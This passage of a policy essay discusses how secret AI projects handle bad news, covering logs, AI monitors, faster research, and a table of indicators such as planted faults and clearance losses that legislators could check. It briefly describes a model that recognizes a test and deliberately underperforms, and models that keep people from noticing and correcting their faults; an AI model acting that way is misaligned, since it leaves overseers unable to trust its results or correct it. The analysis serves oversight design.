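Automatic logs are a clearer improvement. An AI laboratory can record every test and replay it years later, whereas Mayak's investigators never learned who had made the unrecorded plutonium transfer. But the logs help only people who are allowed to read them, and they also record who reads them. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began monitoring its staff for unusual behavior and requiring two people to approve risky tasks. Similar monitoring at an AI laboratory may flag an engineer as a possible spy for opening 400 old files at night to check a safety result.

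The older programs had nothing like an AI system that could report faults or hide them. An AI monitor could read every log and, unlike an employee, would not risk a career by reporting a fault. But if it checked a million actions a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would get 1,000 false alarms a day and would soon stop reading them. The leadership could also retrain the monitor to ignore embarrassing results or to identify employees who seemed likely to complain.

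Kokotajlo separates faults that leave a model's behavior visible from faults that lead the model to stop people from noticing and correcting them, which a cracked pipe cannot do. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a model that recognizes a test and deliberately performs badly so that its developers underestimate it. Even a completely honest staff could then pass a false result through all five steps. This makes independent methods of checking more valuable and the loss of a single human warning more harmful.

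The hazards are also less well understood. AI experts disagree widely about which risks are serious, and a survey of 111 of them found that most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Managers who want to dismiss a warning can therefore nearly always find a respectable expert who agrees. In a coerced project, staff who are unsure would have even more reason to keep quiet, because they could not prove they were right.

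Faster research would make these problems worse. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. At that speed, a project would do as much research in the 14 days an inspector general has to assess a complaint as it does now in 420 days. An AI project could follow Rickover's practice of rejecting poorly understood designs only if its leaders were willing to go slower than the technology allowed.

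### Signs an observer could check

Legislators with security clearances could ask a secret project for figures on how it handles bad news, even though outsiders could not inspect its models. The Inspector General Act already requires reports to Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the public versions of the Defense Department's reports can leave out material that would threaten national security. Most of the figures below would reveal very little to a foreign spy.

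| Sign | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | Many minor ones, from most teams | Few or none, or a sudden fall after a punishment |
| Deliberately planted faults | Staff report most of them | Staff miss them, or notice and say nothing |
| Halts to training | Several a year, some of them mistaken | None, although staff have the power |
| Dissent panels and the board | They sometimes rule against the leadership | They never do |
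| Resignations | Scattered, and people can explain their reasons | Clusters among safety staff, or none because staff cannot leave |
| Clearances | Dissenters lose them as often as colleagues do | Dissenters lose them more often |
| Warnings to other laboratories | Within days | After months, or only after a leak |

As with drug errors in the hospital units Edmondson studied, a higher near-miss count can be a good sign. A new project with a healthy culture should report more near misses in its second year than in its first, as people learn that reporting is safe. Planted faults are the best check on reporting, because inspectors know how many there were. If inspectors hide 40 small errors in test results and staff report 30, the project's other counts deserve some trust, but if staff report only six, a low near-miss count is little evidence of safety.

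Inspectors can look for retaliation by comparing how often dissenters and other staff lose their clearances. Suppose 2% of the project's staff lose their clearances each year and 50 people file dissents. On average, one of the 50 would lose a clearance each year by chance. Chance alone would produce five or more losses in only about one year in 300. The agency might have good reasons in some of the five cases, so the figure would justify an investigation but would not prove retaliation. Inspectors should count suspensions as well as revocations.

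A low resignation rate would be weak evidence that staff were content if they had handed over their passports, as some at DeepSeek reportedly did. Observers would learn more from former staff, if the project let them speak to a congressional committee without first asking their old managers.
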